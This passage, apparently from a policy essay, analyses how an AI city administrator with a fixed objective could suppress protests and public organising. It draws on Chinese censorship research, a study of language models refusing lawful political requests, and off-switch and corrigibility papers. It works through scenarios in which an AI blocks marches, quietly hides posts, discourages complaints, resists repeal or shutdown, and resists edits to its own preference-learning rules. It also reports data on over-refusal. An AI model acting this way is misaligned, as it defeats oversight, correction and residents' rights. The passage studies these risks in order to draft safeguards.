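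Some arguments in this dispute could also be used to justify giving the decision to an AI system. *'Serious Disruption' Written Evidence*, from the police-powers campaign group StopWatch, complains that 43 police forces cannot apply a word like "serious" consistently. A single administrator could apply one threshold everywhere, but it would also apply any bias everywhere. The 2026 Act lets commanders in control rooms impose conditions on a march in progress, because they may know more about the situation than officers at the scene. An AI system that monitors every camera and bus might know even more. Section 12 leaves the decision to a police officer, but an officer who routinely accepted the system's recommendation would add little protection.

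### Health codes in Henan

Officials can also stop a protest without restricting the event. In 2022 several rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan froze their customers' savings, and depositors planned to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. China was then using health codes on mobile phones to control Covid-19. A green code let its holder travel and enter buildings, while a red one meant quarantine. In June, depositors found that their codes had turned red although they had no known exposure to the virus. The city's disciplinary authority later announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without authorisation, and it punished five of the officials.

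The case shows how easily people can use an administrative power to suppress protest once they can restrict individuals' movements through a database. Nobody had to ban a demonstration, and the depositors had no refusal to appeal against. But human officials made this decision, and the health-code system had no objective that the depositors threatened, so the case does not show an administrator suppressing protest for the sake of its score.

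An AI administrator with a fixed objective could use such a power in the same way without an official ordering it. Suppose its mandate covered both public health and public order, and it could choose how cautious to be about each traveller. Being slightly more cautious with people who were likely to protest would improve its public-order figures, and it could justify each red code as a precaution. Investigators in Henan could identify the people who had abused the system, but in this case there might be no such person, because the administrator could have settled on the extra caution simply because it produced better scores.

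### What a permit rule needs

Chicago's scheme is a useful model for a drafter, but its safeguards are aimed at human officials who might dislike a group or act carelessly. An AI administrator could comply with all of them and still move the bus march.

A closed list of grounds prevents the administrator from inventing a new reason for each refusal. The list should cover conditions as well as refusals and exclude any effect the protest might have on policy. But almost any list will include traffic, and the administrator could cite traffic when its real reason is the chance that the protest leads to repeal. The rule should therefore also require that the listed harm justify the restriction by itself. In the bus example, moving the march gains 2 points from reduced disruption and loses 2 points, so the condition would fail if the rule gave any weight to the marchers' interest in being seen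 by the council.

Written reasons make this possible to check if they include the forecasts for both routes, the cost of the change and the threshold the administrator applied. They should also state which other marches it counted towards cumulative disruption and how it drew the area. The administrator could meet Chicago's requirement to suggest alternatives by offering the outlying street. A better rule would require it to offer the alternative closest to the original request in place, time and visibility.

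Deadlines matter because a late permit can be as useless as a refusal. Chicago's 28-day limit may suit a festival, but it would be too long for residents who learn of a council vote three weeks beforehand. The drafter could set a shorter limit for protests about an imminent decision and let the march go ahead as requested if the administrator misses it, so that the administrator would not gain by delaying.

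The person who hears an appeal must not be judged by the same score as the administrator. In Chicago the first appeal went to the head of the same park authority. If appeals against the transport administrator's decisions went to a second AI system with the same mandate, that system would also compare 84 with 76 and uphold the condition. A human manager whose bonus depended on journey times might do the same. A judge has no stake in the bus network and can consider what the marchers lose.

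Even a good appeal system would do little to deter the administrator. Suppose there is a probability *j* that an appeal restores the original route. If it does, the administrator scores 74, which is the score for toleration minus the 2 points lost by rerouting. Moving the march therefore has an expected score of 84 − 10*j*, so it is still the better choice unless *j* is above 80 per cent. Such a high rate is unlikely because many organisers would not appeal.

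The drafter could subtract points for each lost appeal. With a penalty of 10 points, the break-even probability would fall to 40 per cent. But the administrator would also gain by discouraging appeals, for example by issuing decisions on a Friday evening or offering organisers a slightly better route if they agreed not to appeal. To limit this, a mandate could require the independent reviewer to examine every refusal or change of route, even if the organisers do not complain.

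## Information control: blocking organisation while still learning from complaint

A fixed objective gives an AI administrator a reason to hinder public organising while still welcoming private complaints. By the time residents apply for a march permit, they have found one another, agreed on a demand and chosen a date. An administrator that ran the city's websites, apps or information desks could make it harder for them to get that far. But silencing everyone would lower its score, because it would stop hearing from residents about faults it would benefit from fixing.

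### The complaint form and the public page

Suppose the transport administrator in the bus example runs the city's travel app, which has a private form for reporting faults and a public page where residents discuss the new network and arrange to meet. Closing the page has the same effect on the score as refusing the march permit. The network also has the hidden routing fault from the earlier comparison, and fixing it would add 30 points. There is a 50 per cent chance that the form alone would reveal the fault, and a 60 per cent chance that the form and the page together would.

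| | Both open | Form only | Both closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without a repair | 76 | 91 | 91 |
| Chance of finding the fault | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Expected value of the repair | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| **Expected score** | **94** | **106** | **91** |

By closing the page, the administrator loses 3 points of information and gains 15 points elsewhere. Closing the form as well would lose another 15 points for no benefit, because private reports don't help residents find one another. These sums leave out the chance that repeal would cancel the repair. Including it would make closing the page look slightly better.

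The administrator can't use an objection to the network's purpose, but it has no reason to suppress one sent through the form, because nobody else reads those submissions. If the same objection appeared on the public page, it might persuade other residents, who might then persuade the council.

The administrator could also control information without deleting anything. It needs to know how many complaints come from each district, but it could keep the totals private so that residents don't learn how many of their neighbours are unhappy. It could design the complaint form with boxes for lateness, cancellations and crowding, but none for objections to the network's purpose.

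### Criticism and organising on Chinese social media

The closest evidence for this kind of selective control comes from human censors. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) examines whether Chinese censors try to remove criticism of the state, its leaders and its policies, or anything connected with people acting together outside government control, critical or not.

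The researchers downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could remove them, and later checked which had disappeared. They collected about 3.7 million posts in 85 topic areas and analysed a random sample of 127,283. They found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and traced each to an event, such as a protest, a new policy or a film release.

Censors removed about 13 per cent of all posts. The share they removed rose by an average of 27 percentage points during bursts of posts about collective action, and fell slightly during bursts about government policy and other news. For three collective action events, including protests in Inner Mongolia, censors removed about 80 per cent of posts supporting the state and of posts criticising it. For three contentious policy topics, including the one-child policy, they removed about 10 per cent of both kinds.

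For example, the censors left online a post that called a city government shameless and greedy, but removed one that defended the state's record on housing demolition after a bombing in Fuzhou. They also removed posts about a rumour that the iodine in salt protects against radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, but it had caused a rush to buy salt.

Censors removed pornography and criticism of themselves at a high rate all the time, so neither fit the pattern. An administrator that ran its own filter might also block criticism of the filter, since public anger could lead the council to take it away.

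The 2013 study could not observe posts that websites held back before publication. To include them, King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, wrote 1,200 different posts and submitted them to 100 sites between April and July 2013. Each account posted once about a collective action event and once about another event, supporting the government in one post and criticising it in the other. The researchers chose at random which post was critical.

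Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether the writing supported or criticised the government made no clear difference. The estimates for 12 events fell evenly on either side of zero, and only one was statistically distinguishable from zero.

King and colleagues explain that central leaders might tolerate criticism because, if a local official is severely criticised for corruption or incompetence, they can replace that official before people protest. The criticism gives the leaders information about means, which they use much as a transport administrator would use reports of late buses. The researchers found no evidence on whether anyone designed the censorship rule or whether it emerged from many censors' work. An AI administrator might also arrive at such a rule by trial and error.

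However, China's leaders don't face competitive elections, so criticism by itself threatens them less than a crowd does. Enough public criticism could lead an elected city council to repeal the bus network even if nobody marched. An AI administrator under such a council would therefore have a reason to restrict some public criticism that Chinese censors left alone.

### When toleration stops paying

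A ruler may also learn from protest itself. In *Regularizing Rioting*, Lorentzen (2013) uses a formal model and a close study of China to argue that an authoritarian regime can gain by tolerating, and even encouraging, small protests about narrow economic grievances. These protests help the regime identify dangerously discontented groups and monitor its lower officials, which is difficult without competitive elections or a free press. King and colleagues summarise another of Lorentzen's models, in which a regime balances an open press against censorship to reduce local corruption while staying in power.

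The protest model predicts that protests will be most common where discontent is moderate. The bus example suggests one reason. Suppose a picket about one badly placed stop causes no disruption. The administrator would lose 6 points by closing the public page to prevent it, 3 for the act of suppression and 3 for the lost information. It would therefore tolerate the picket if that raised the chance of repeal by less than 6 percentage points. Residents would have little reason to picket where nearly everyone is content. But if many already wanted the network scrapped, the same picket could start a campaign for repeal, and the administrator would gain by preventing it.

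Administrators may also act before they know whether anyone will protest. The GDELT Project's *Measuring The Tolerance Of The State* summarises a working paper that defines a regime's tolerance as the cost of repression divided by the cost of protest. A regime with low tolerance represses as soon as a protest is likely enough. In the bus example, a march would lose the administrator 18 points, 15 from repeal and 3 from disruption. If closing the page lost it only the 3 points for suppression, it would close the page once the chance of a march passed one in six. Because it also values what residents say there, the threshold rises to one in three, but it would still close the page to prevent a march that probably wouldn't have happened.

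A ruler may also stop tolerating protest as its capacity to repress it grows. Slantchev and Matush (2019), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, conclude from a game-theoretic model that rulers who can fully repress political action do so, while rulers with moderate capacity may allow open contestation. If the same holds for an AI administrator, its tolerance under limited powers would be a poor guide to its behaviour under greater ones.

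### What language models refuse to help with

A city's information desk might soon use a language model to help residents write complaints, letters and petitions. The model could hinder organising just by declining to help. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for this kind of refusal. Four were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four were American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and two were small models whose weights anyone can download.

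Each model received 216 political requests on 18 topics, such as pensions and voter identification. All the requests were lawful and peaceful. The user wanted either to organise others or to research and write something alone, and either supported or opposed the government's policy. The setting was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, and within each topic only the place names and the word for the government differed between settings. The table shows the percentage of English requests that the models refused outright.

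| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place | Organising | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Small, downloadable | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused the same request for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels. The Chinese models also refused 54 per cent of requests to organise in support of the government, compared with 24 per cent of requests to express support alone. Organising raised their refusal rate by 27 percentage points, while opposing the government raised it by 15. Across 12 apolitical requests, such as one about a charity book drive, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 points.

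These refusals depend on both the country and the potential for collective action, so they fairly closely match the threats a Chinese ruler would perceive. But they are less selective than the human censors. The Chinese models refused 42 per cent of requests to criticise the government without organising anyone, although such criticism could show a ruler what is going wrong. The models could distinguish this kind of criticism from mobilisation. When the same models were asked to classify requests instead of fulfilling them, the three that always complied labelled it as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time.

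Liu and colleagues can't say why, but they raise the possibility that developers err on the side of refusing because the penalty is greater for allowing a forbidden request than for refusing a harmless one. The 2014 experiment found something similar on Chinese websites. Government-run sites held more posts for automatic review than private sites did, apparently because their staff could lose their jobs for letting the wrong post through. The same problem could arise if a city bought its information desk from a contractor who was penalised for letting dangerous posts through but gained nothing from useful complaints. The contractor's filter would then block more than the administrator's own objective favours.

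The study does not show that a fixed objective causes selective refusal, because these models have no score that protest threatens. Its broader comparison of Chinese and American models is also weak. The gap between them was 18 points wider on political requests than on other harmful ones, but a difference at least that large would arise in about a quarter of random groupings of the eight models. The comparison between settings is more convincing because it holds the model and the request constant.

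Selective control would now be easier to automate. In 2013, most websites' automatic review relied on keywords and did little to distinguish posts about collective action from other posts, so human censors did most of that work. A system that can tell criticism from organising nine times out of ten could replace much of this labour, although the researchers' requests were much tidier than real posts.

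It would also be harder to detect. Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user sees a refusal. Even the user may not notice an indirect refusal. When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, 23 per cent of the answers to political requests gave heavily qualified help or redirected the user without openly refusing, compared with 2 per cent in English.

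### When people stop reporting

In the example so far, the complaint form works equally well whatever happens to the public page. In practice, residents who see organisers punished may stop using the form too. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), a paper on how AI systems might displace the officials they advise, retells a story from China's Qin dynasty. The chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later had the officials who called it a deer prosecuted, and the others became terrified of him. The emperor still had the right to command, but nobody would tell him the truth.

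An administrator with the public-order mandate counts recorded complaints as failures, so its score would rise if residents became too afraid to complain. Suppose 1,000 residents a month have a reason to complain and 40 per cent do so, producing 400 complaints. After a crackdown, conditions worsen and 1,500 residents have a reason to complain, but only 20 per cent dare to. The administrator records 300 complaints and reports an improvement of a quarter, although the number of residents with grievances has risen by half. It has no incentive to repair its data, because accurate data would lower its score. Chinese officials with petition targets were in much the same position.

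The transport administrator is different because it measures journey times directly, so it needs the complaints to find faults. If it fines the organisers publicly, and fear cuts the chance that the form reveals the fault from 50 to 20 per cent, its expected score falls from 106 to 97. That is still more than the 94 it would get by leaving the page open. Leaving the page open would score higher only if the chance fell below 10 per cent.

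The administrator would score higher than with the fines if it left the page open but showed the organisers' posts to fewer people. The chance of repeal might fall only to 8 per cent rather than 5, but residents would have no punishment to fear and would keep using the form. The expected score would be 103. In this example, the value of information leads the administrator to suppress the march in a way that other residents won't notice, instead of tolerating it.

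The administrator's need for information would give it more reason to tolerate organising if residents knew about serious faults that no sensor could detect, and if they stopped reporting as soon as anyone interfered with organising. Neither condition is certain to last. Tracking devices on buses already reveal many delays without residents' reports. The sensors and the score would both miss some problems. For example, if a woman waits 90 minutes for her bus, gives up and stays at home, the average travel time of the remaining passengers falls.

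A lack of complaints is therefore as hard to interpret as a lack of arrests. Niu calls this the "Paradox of Silence". Robodebt, for example, was an Australian scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients. According to Niu, its calculations were presumed correct and poor people had to prove otherwise, so ministers did not face the harm until its scale forced a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry.

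Niu also compared ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. After a country improved its online public services, a public database of AI failures was less likely to record an incident there. The evidence is thin, with 80 observations in the main test and only six countries in a second one. Niu accepts that it cannot show whether there were fewer failures or whether fewer of them became public.

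### Keeping complaints and disagreement in the record

An administrator that summarises complaints for the council decides what councillors read. If its objective is to minimise travel time, it will class an objection to the network's purpose as irrelevant. Its summary could then report every late bus accurately and leave out everything people said about what the network is for. Niu makes four proposals for AI systems that advise officials, and a drafter could adapt them to protest.

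One safeguard is to log the evidence a system finds but leaves out, with a standard reason for each exclusion. For a welfare decision, the log would list the data sources the system used, ignored or cut short. In the bus example, a reviewer could see whether the administrator had marked every request for a hospital stop as irrelevant. The log would be more useful if it also covered posts the administrator hid on the public page and requests its information desk refused.

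Niu also proposes that the system's output come with a written critique and a record of how someone resolved the disagreement. A second AI system with the same mandate would be no better suited to writing the critique than to hearing permit appeals. A drafter could instead give the task to a residents' advocate who is allowed to argue that the mandate is wrong, and require the council to reply.

Councillors may still approve a fluent summary without reading the complaints behind it. For high-stakes decisions, Niu recommends a compulsory delay in which the official must examine the evidence or write down reasons for approving. Suppliers have little incentive to slow their own products, so Niu expects such delays to come mainly from regulation and public purchasing rules. For information control, the delay should apply before the administrator closes a page or hides a post, but not before it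 restores one, because delaying restoration would help it suppress protest.

The last proposal is to separate the people who optimise a measure from those who judge whether the system is safe. The judges could block a release, and a record of the releases they had blocked would show their independence. The same principle suggests that an independent office should receive complaints about an administrator directly, publish the totals and decide whether the public page stays open. The administrator would still get the fault reports it needs, but could no longer raise its score by discouraging or reclassifying complaints.

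These records would omit complaints that residents were too frightened to make. The independent office could use anonymous surveys to look for them, though people who hide their views from officials may also hide them from a survey.

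## Making the administrator uncertain about its ends

Every administrator in the examples so far is certain of its aim, so a march against the aim itself can only lower its score. Suppose instead that the transport administrator has to serve residents but doesn't know whether they most want short journeys. An objection to the network's purpose would then help it decide well, and preventing the march would remove that help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out this case for one robot and one person. Their result can be used to calculate how uncertain the administrator must be, and how reliable the protest must be, before tolerating the march becomes the better choice.

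### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. She knows U, which may be negative, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields zero. Or it can announce the action and wait, and she then either lets it go ahead, yielding U, or switches it off, yielding zero. The robot's payoff always equals hers, so it gains nothing from an action that harms her.

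Their first theorem is that if she always chooses what is better for her, waiting is never worse than the other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, even if it is highly confident that the action is good. This is because she lets the robot continue if the action is good and switches it off if the action would do harm. The gain from waiting is the smaller of the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good and the expected harm from the cases where it is bad.

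A corollary is that a robot that is certain of U learns nothing from her decision, so waiting for it is as good as acting only if she never makes a mistake. If there is any chance that she will block a good action, the robot does better by bypassing her. A fixed-objective administrator has the same incentive, because it counts every repeal of a high-scoring network as a mistake.

The theorem also requires her choice to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

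### An uncertain version of the bus example

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not discuss protest, but the moves translate fairly directly. The robot's action corresponds to the new bus network. Blocking the march and keeping the network corresponds to bypassing the person, and withdrawing the network corresponds to the robot switching itself off. Tolerating the march and accepting its political effect corresponds to waiting, and repeal corresponds to pressing the switch.

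The network's value is now its value to residents, whatever they turn out to want, instead of the travel time it saves. The administrator assigns a 70 per cent probability that the network is worth +100 and a 30 per cent probability that it is worth −150 because residents care more about the stops they lost. The figures leave out disruption and the cost of suppression, which the fixed-objective version included, to isolate the value of the information the protest provides.

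| | Network is good (70%) | Network is bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the protest | 100 | −150 | 25 |
| Withdraw the network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tolerate an accurate protest | 100 | 0 | 70 |

If a protest is accurate, meaning that it leads to repeal only if the network is bad, tolerating it gains the administrator 45 points more than blocking it, because doing so avoids a 30 per cent chance of losing 150. If the administrator were certain the network was worth +100, blocking and tolerating would both yield 100 and the gain would be zero.

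Real protests can be wrong. If *q* is the probability that the protest leads to the right outcome, whether the network is good or bad, toleration is worth

0.7 × *q* × 100 − 0.3 × (1 − *q*) × 150 = 115*q* − 45

Blocking is worth 25, so toleration is better only if *q* is above 70/115, or about 0.61. If the administrator were 95 per cent confident in the network, blocking would be worth 87.5 and toleration 102.5*q* − 7.5, so *q* would have to be above about 0.93. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) puts the off-switch game in the same form, with one probability for the agent's belief and another for the human's rationality.

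Making the administrator uncertain is therefore not enough. At 60 per cent confidence, it would tolerate any protest that was right more than half the time. At 95 per cent, it would still be uncertain but would suppress a protest that was right nine times out of ten.

### A crowd is not one person

The person in the game knows her own preferences and presses the switch herself. In a city, the residents who march, those who stay at home and the councillors who vote are different people, and *q* has to cover the whole process from the start of the protest to the council's decision.

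Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, make it possible to separate the two kinds of mistake. They showed that for any belief and any pattern of human error, the robot's best choice depends on five numbers. These are the probability that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the probability that the person chooses correctly in each case. For the bus network, the gain from toleration becomes

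45 × (probability that a bad network is repealed) − 70 × (probability that a good one is)

In the fixed version, toleration meant a 20 per cent chance of repeal, which could only count as a loss. In this version, the effect of toleration depends on which networks the council repeals. If it repeals 20 per cent of bad networks and no good ones, toleration gains 9 points. If it repeals 20 per cent of all networks regardless of merit, toleration loses 5 points. If residents march against every change and the council always gives in, toleration loses 25 points, because no network survives.

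People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who lets an action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 100, a city that behaved like her would keep a network worth +100 about 73 per cent of the time and one worth −150 about 18 per cent of the time. Toleration would then be worth about 43, well above 25. But a network can do great harm to a few hundred people who are too ill to march, so a city won't always notice larger harms more reliably.

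For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve, the same trade-off fits in one formula, where the gain from waiting is σ² × *s* − |μ| × P(C). Here μ is the mean of the belief and σ² its variance, *s* is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with the action's value, and P(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overrode it at random. "The Off-Switch Game" gives an example where this term is larger, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. Governments that suppress protest often describe the protesters as similarly unable to judge what is good for them, and an administrator that estimated *q* from official assessments would inherit that view.

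Disagreement can also make a crowd look unreliable. Suppose people near the hospital protest for their stop in March, and commuters protest against it in May. An administrator that treated the city as one person would conclude that she keeps changing her mind, and would lower *q* although nobody's views had changed. An individual can look unreliable too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will seem irrational to the robot, because she may answer differently each time. A consultation that makes residents rank hospital access against journey time, with no way to decline, could therefore give the administrator a reason to ignore them.

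The administrator may also know things that residents don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot in this position may bypass even a perfectly rational person. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows which version of an operating system she has, and only the robot knows which version the deletion code suits. Code for the old version gains 3 points if it matches and loses 1 if it doesn't, while code for the new version gains or loses 5. If the robot always asks before running the code, they average at most 1 point. If it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, they average 1.75, since a mistake with the old code does little harm.

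The bus administrator might similarly tolerate protest about changes that could do serious damage and block protest about minor ones. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the robot already knows everything the person knows, it loses nothing by never asking. Giving the council more of the administrator's data might not prevent this, because they found that the robot sometimes defers less to better-informed people. If the administrator could communicate everything it knew, however, the council could make every decision without loss.

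*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* identifies three other assumptions behind the original result: there is a single round, the person is rational and her feedback is free. None of these holds for a protest movement. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether systems that each allow human intervention will still do so when they interact. A transport administrator that expected a rival agency to claim the same road space without consulting anyone might decide that it couldn't wait for a march.

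### Learning what residents want

The original game leaves out how the robot forms its belief about U. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add a step in which the person first sends a message consisting of her choices between pairs of options. The robot uses the message to estimate her preferences and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. Wängberg and colleagues' irrational human in effect tries to minimise her own welfare. Benavoli and colleagues replace her with one who tries to choose well but can't always tell similar options apart.

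Their conclusions match the original ones. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, and one with some uncertainty defers only if that uncertainty is large enough relative to her mistakes.

In 1,000 simulations, a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. When the robot kept only its single best estimate of those preferences, as a standard neural network does, it never deferred to her. When it also tracked how unsure it was, even roughly, it sometimes did. A supplier could therefore satisfy a mandate to "learn what residents want" with a system that never tolerates protest, because the system could learn their preferences without tracking how unsure it is about them.

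The result changes when communication carries a penalty. A robot with no uncertainty then disables the switch even when the person is perfectly rational, because asking her incurs the penalty and tells it nothing. Marching takes up people's time and sometimes loses them wages. If protest is right 70 per cent of the time, toleration is worth 35.5 in the bus example, a gain of 10.5 over blocking. An administrator that valued the marchers' lost time at more than 10.5 points would refuse the permit to spare them that loss. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalise messages to the robot. For protest, the mandate would have to stop the administrator from counting the marchers' effort as a loss.

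### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that uncertainty doesn't solve the problem even for one person. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains his objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, and prints his exchange with Russell. The game leaves out the robot's option to prevent the shutdown, keep learning what the person wants, and then act on what it has learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the gap, since in their model pressing the switch is the only source of information about the objective.

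In the bus example, toleration has an expected value of 47 if protest is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the administrator can also survey residents and reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time. If it blocks the march, runs the survey and decides for itself, the expected value rises to 58.5. So an administrator that has no fixed aim and is trying to do what residents want would still stop them from pressing for repeal.

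Confidence also grows as evidence accumulates. Suppose a survey that is right 80 per cent of the time gives the network a favourable result. The probability that the network is good rises from 70 to about 90 per cent, and the bar for tolerating protest rises from 0.61 to 0.86. A second favourable survey raises the bar to 0.96, so the administrator would refuse a march in June that it would have permitted in January.

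If the surveys are sound, this is hard to fault. When the evidence strongly favours the network, deferring to a march that is right only 80 per cent of the time is more likely to cause a mistake than to correct one. Yudkowsky's objection matters when the administrator's final belief is wrong, because by then nobody can persuade it to defer.

Russell replied that a robot with a suitable prior, meaning its probabilities before it sees any evidence, should never become certain of something false, and that it will act cautiously and ask permission as long as it might learn more. He also argued that people would probably still be much better off with a robot that ended up only slightly wrong about what they want than if they had relied on their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that the robot will stop deferring once it expects no further evidence worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain.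 Because it can foresee that moment, it has a reason to protect itself now. He also thinks that any learning rule we currently know how to state would end up far from what people value.

Russell also replies that it is no problem for the robot to keep observing if this is guaranteed to be harmless, and that the objection fails if it isn't. Running a bad bus network while surveying residents does harm. If the survey takes the first of the network's five years, and the network's value is spread evenly over them, blocking the march and deciding a year later is worth 51.8 instead of 58.5. That is still more than the 47 from tolerating a protest that is right 80 per cent of the time, but less than the 52.75 from tolerating one that is right 85 per cent of the time. When people can be wrong, the harm done while learning weakens the administrator's reason to wait for its own answer, but may not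 remove it.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. This seems quite likely for a city administrator, because it can learn only about the aims its designers included. If they gave it three possibilities (short journeys, wide coverage and low fares), it would interpret every march as evidence for one of them. Some of the Dublin protesters objected that nobody had consulted them, which is not one of the three. However many such marches it saw, the administrator could not arrive at that explanation, but it could become more confident in a wrong one.

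### Errors in the prior or the model of people

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, calculated the effect of a mistake in the robot's model. The robot can do a safe task worth 1 or a risky task that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows which value is correct and tells the robot what to do. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the robot values the bad outcome at +54. A faulty robot does the risky task whatever she says, and the task turns out to be the bad one in half of those cases, so 5 per cent of all cases lose 50. The average loss of 2.5 is larger than the most the robot can gain, which is 2, so no instructions would make the robot worth using.

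Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot also ignores the instruction to shut down. It is still uncertain about what the human wants, but it interprets all her instructions through the mistaken formula. The theorem on waiting doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs correctly reflect its evidence. Carey points out that people need a shutdown button most when other safeguards have failed, so the button should work without them.

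In the bus example, the software would make a comparable error if it treated any public attention to the network as a sign that residents valued it. Each march would then raise the administrator's confidence and give it more reason to block the next one.

A wrong estimate of *q* would be less obvious. If the administrator thinks protest is right half the time when it is right 90 per cent of the time, it will block the march and get 25 instead of 58.5. It will also never discover the mistake, because blocking marches prevents it from seeing how often they are right. To estimate *q* properly, it would have to tolerate some protests that it expects to be wrong, or learn from cities where protest was free.

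Carey's remedy is to force the robot to obey a shutdown instruction regardless of its own calculations. The person can then order the safe task and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one. This yields 0.9 on average, because the robot earns 1 when it works properly and 0 when it is faulty. The remedy fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the person can press the shutdown button. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown doesn't reliably work either. A large reward makes even a working robot shut down, and one that exactly offsets its loss leaves it willing to avoid the button for any trivial gain.

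For the bus administrator, the equivalent remedy is a repeal power that takes effect without its cooperation. But the administrator could still avoid repeal by refusing a march permit, since the council is less likely to consider repeal if nobody marches. A guaranteed repeal power would protect protest only if the administrator also had no say over whether people could call for repeal.

### Writing the uncertainty into a statute

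A statute could make the administrator responsible for serving residents and treat travel time as evidence of how well it does so, not as its aim. Rules made under the statute would also have to list the possible aims, give each a starting probability, and specify how much surveys, complaints and marches should change those probabilities. If the rules omitted these numbers, the supplier would choose them, and "uncertain" would be no more definite than "responsive".

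Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a system does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If it is too confident, people will struggle to correct it, and if it isn't confident enough, it will be ineffective. They also found that making the system more willing to defer reduces its value more sharply when it has more options, as a city administrator would.

Setting the administrator's confidence in the network too high may do a different amount of harm from setting it too low. Suppose a protest is right 80 per cent of the time. If the evidence supports 95 per cent confidence in the network but the statute imposes 70, the administrator tolerates the march and the city loses 13 points on average. If the evidence supports 70 per cent but the statute imposes 95, the administrator blocks the march and the city loses 22. With these figures, a drafter who can't tell which number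 is right should lean towards the lower one.

The council that introduced the network would be a poor choice to set the prior, because it would tend to overestimate the network's chance of success. By choosing 95 per cent, it could give the administrator a nearly fixed objective while still describing the administrator as open to persuasion. The supplier would have a similar interest. An independent body could set the prior better by looking at how often earlier redesigns had turned out badly, including in cities where residents protested freely. It should publish its estimates of the network's chance of success and the reliability of protest, because the administrator would block protests it ought to tolerate if the first estimate were too high or the second too low. Benavoli and colleagues assume that everybody knows the robot's prior, concede that this is unlikely in real applications,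 and suggest research into priors that favour deferring to people when the stakes are high.

The statute could also reset the administrator's confidence periodically. If the probability returned to 70 per cent after each council election, the bar would fall back to 0.61 however many favourable surveys had accumulated. This would discard some good evidence, but it would limit how long an early mistake could last.

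However, the administrator would have a reason to resist changes to these rules. In his exchange with Russell, Yudkowsky argues that such a system wouldn't let people edit the rule by which it learns their preferences. Suppose residents campaign to add "a say in the decision" to the list of aims. Judged by the existing list, the change can only lead the administrator to choose worse networks, so it expects to do worse if the campaign succeeds. The amendment route would then apply to the prior as it does to a fixed objective, and protests about the list would need protection that doesn't depend on the administrator's beliefs.

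## Removing, limiting and constraining parts of the objective

A drafter can also leave the administrator certain of its objective and change what the score counts or which actions the administrator may choose. In the bus example, suppression scores 91 and toleration 76, entirely because suppression makes repeal less likely.

### Credit for a plan that the council repeals

The administrator has less reason to suppress protest if repeal no longer lowers its score. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) suggests a way to do this for an AI that a person can blow up if it turns against people. Ordinarily the AI would gain by seizing the detonator first. Armstrong's method adjusts the AI's score so that its expected total is the same whether or not the explosion happens, which leaves it no reason to interfere with the detonator. Designers can make this change without understanding the rest of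 the objective.

A mandate could apply the idea by crediting the administrator with the full value of any plan the council repeals. A repealed bus network would then count for 100 points, like one that survives. After subtracting points for disruption and the effort of suppression, toleration scores 100 − 4 = 96 and suppression scores 100 − 3 − 1 = 96, so the administrator is indifferent between allowing the march and refusing it.

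The credit has to be exact. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that a system with a shutdown button will make sacrifices to stop people pressing it if shutdown earns too few points, and to get them to press it if shutdown earns too many. With a credit of 90 for a repealed network, toleration would score 94 and suppression 95.5. With a credit of 110, toleration would score 98 and suppression 96.5, and the administrator would have a reason to help the marchers.

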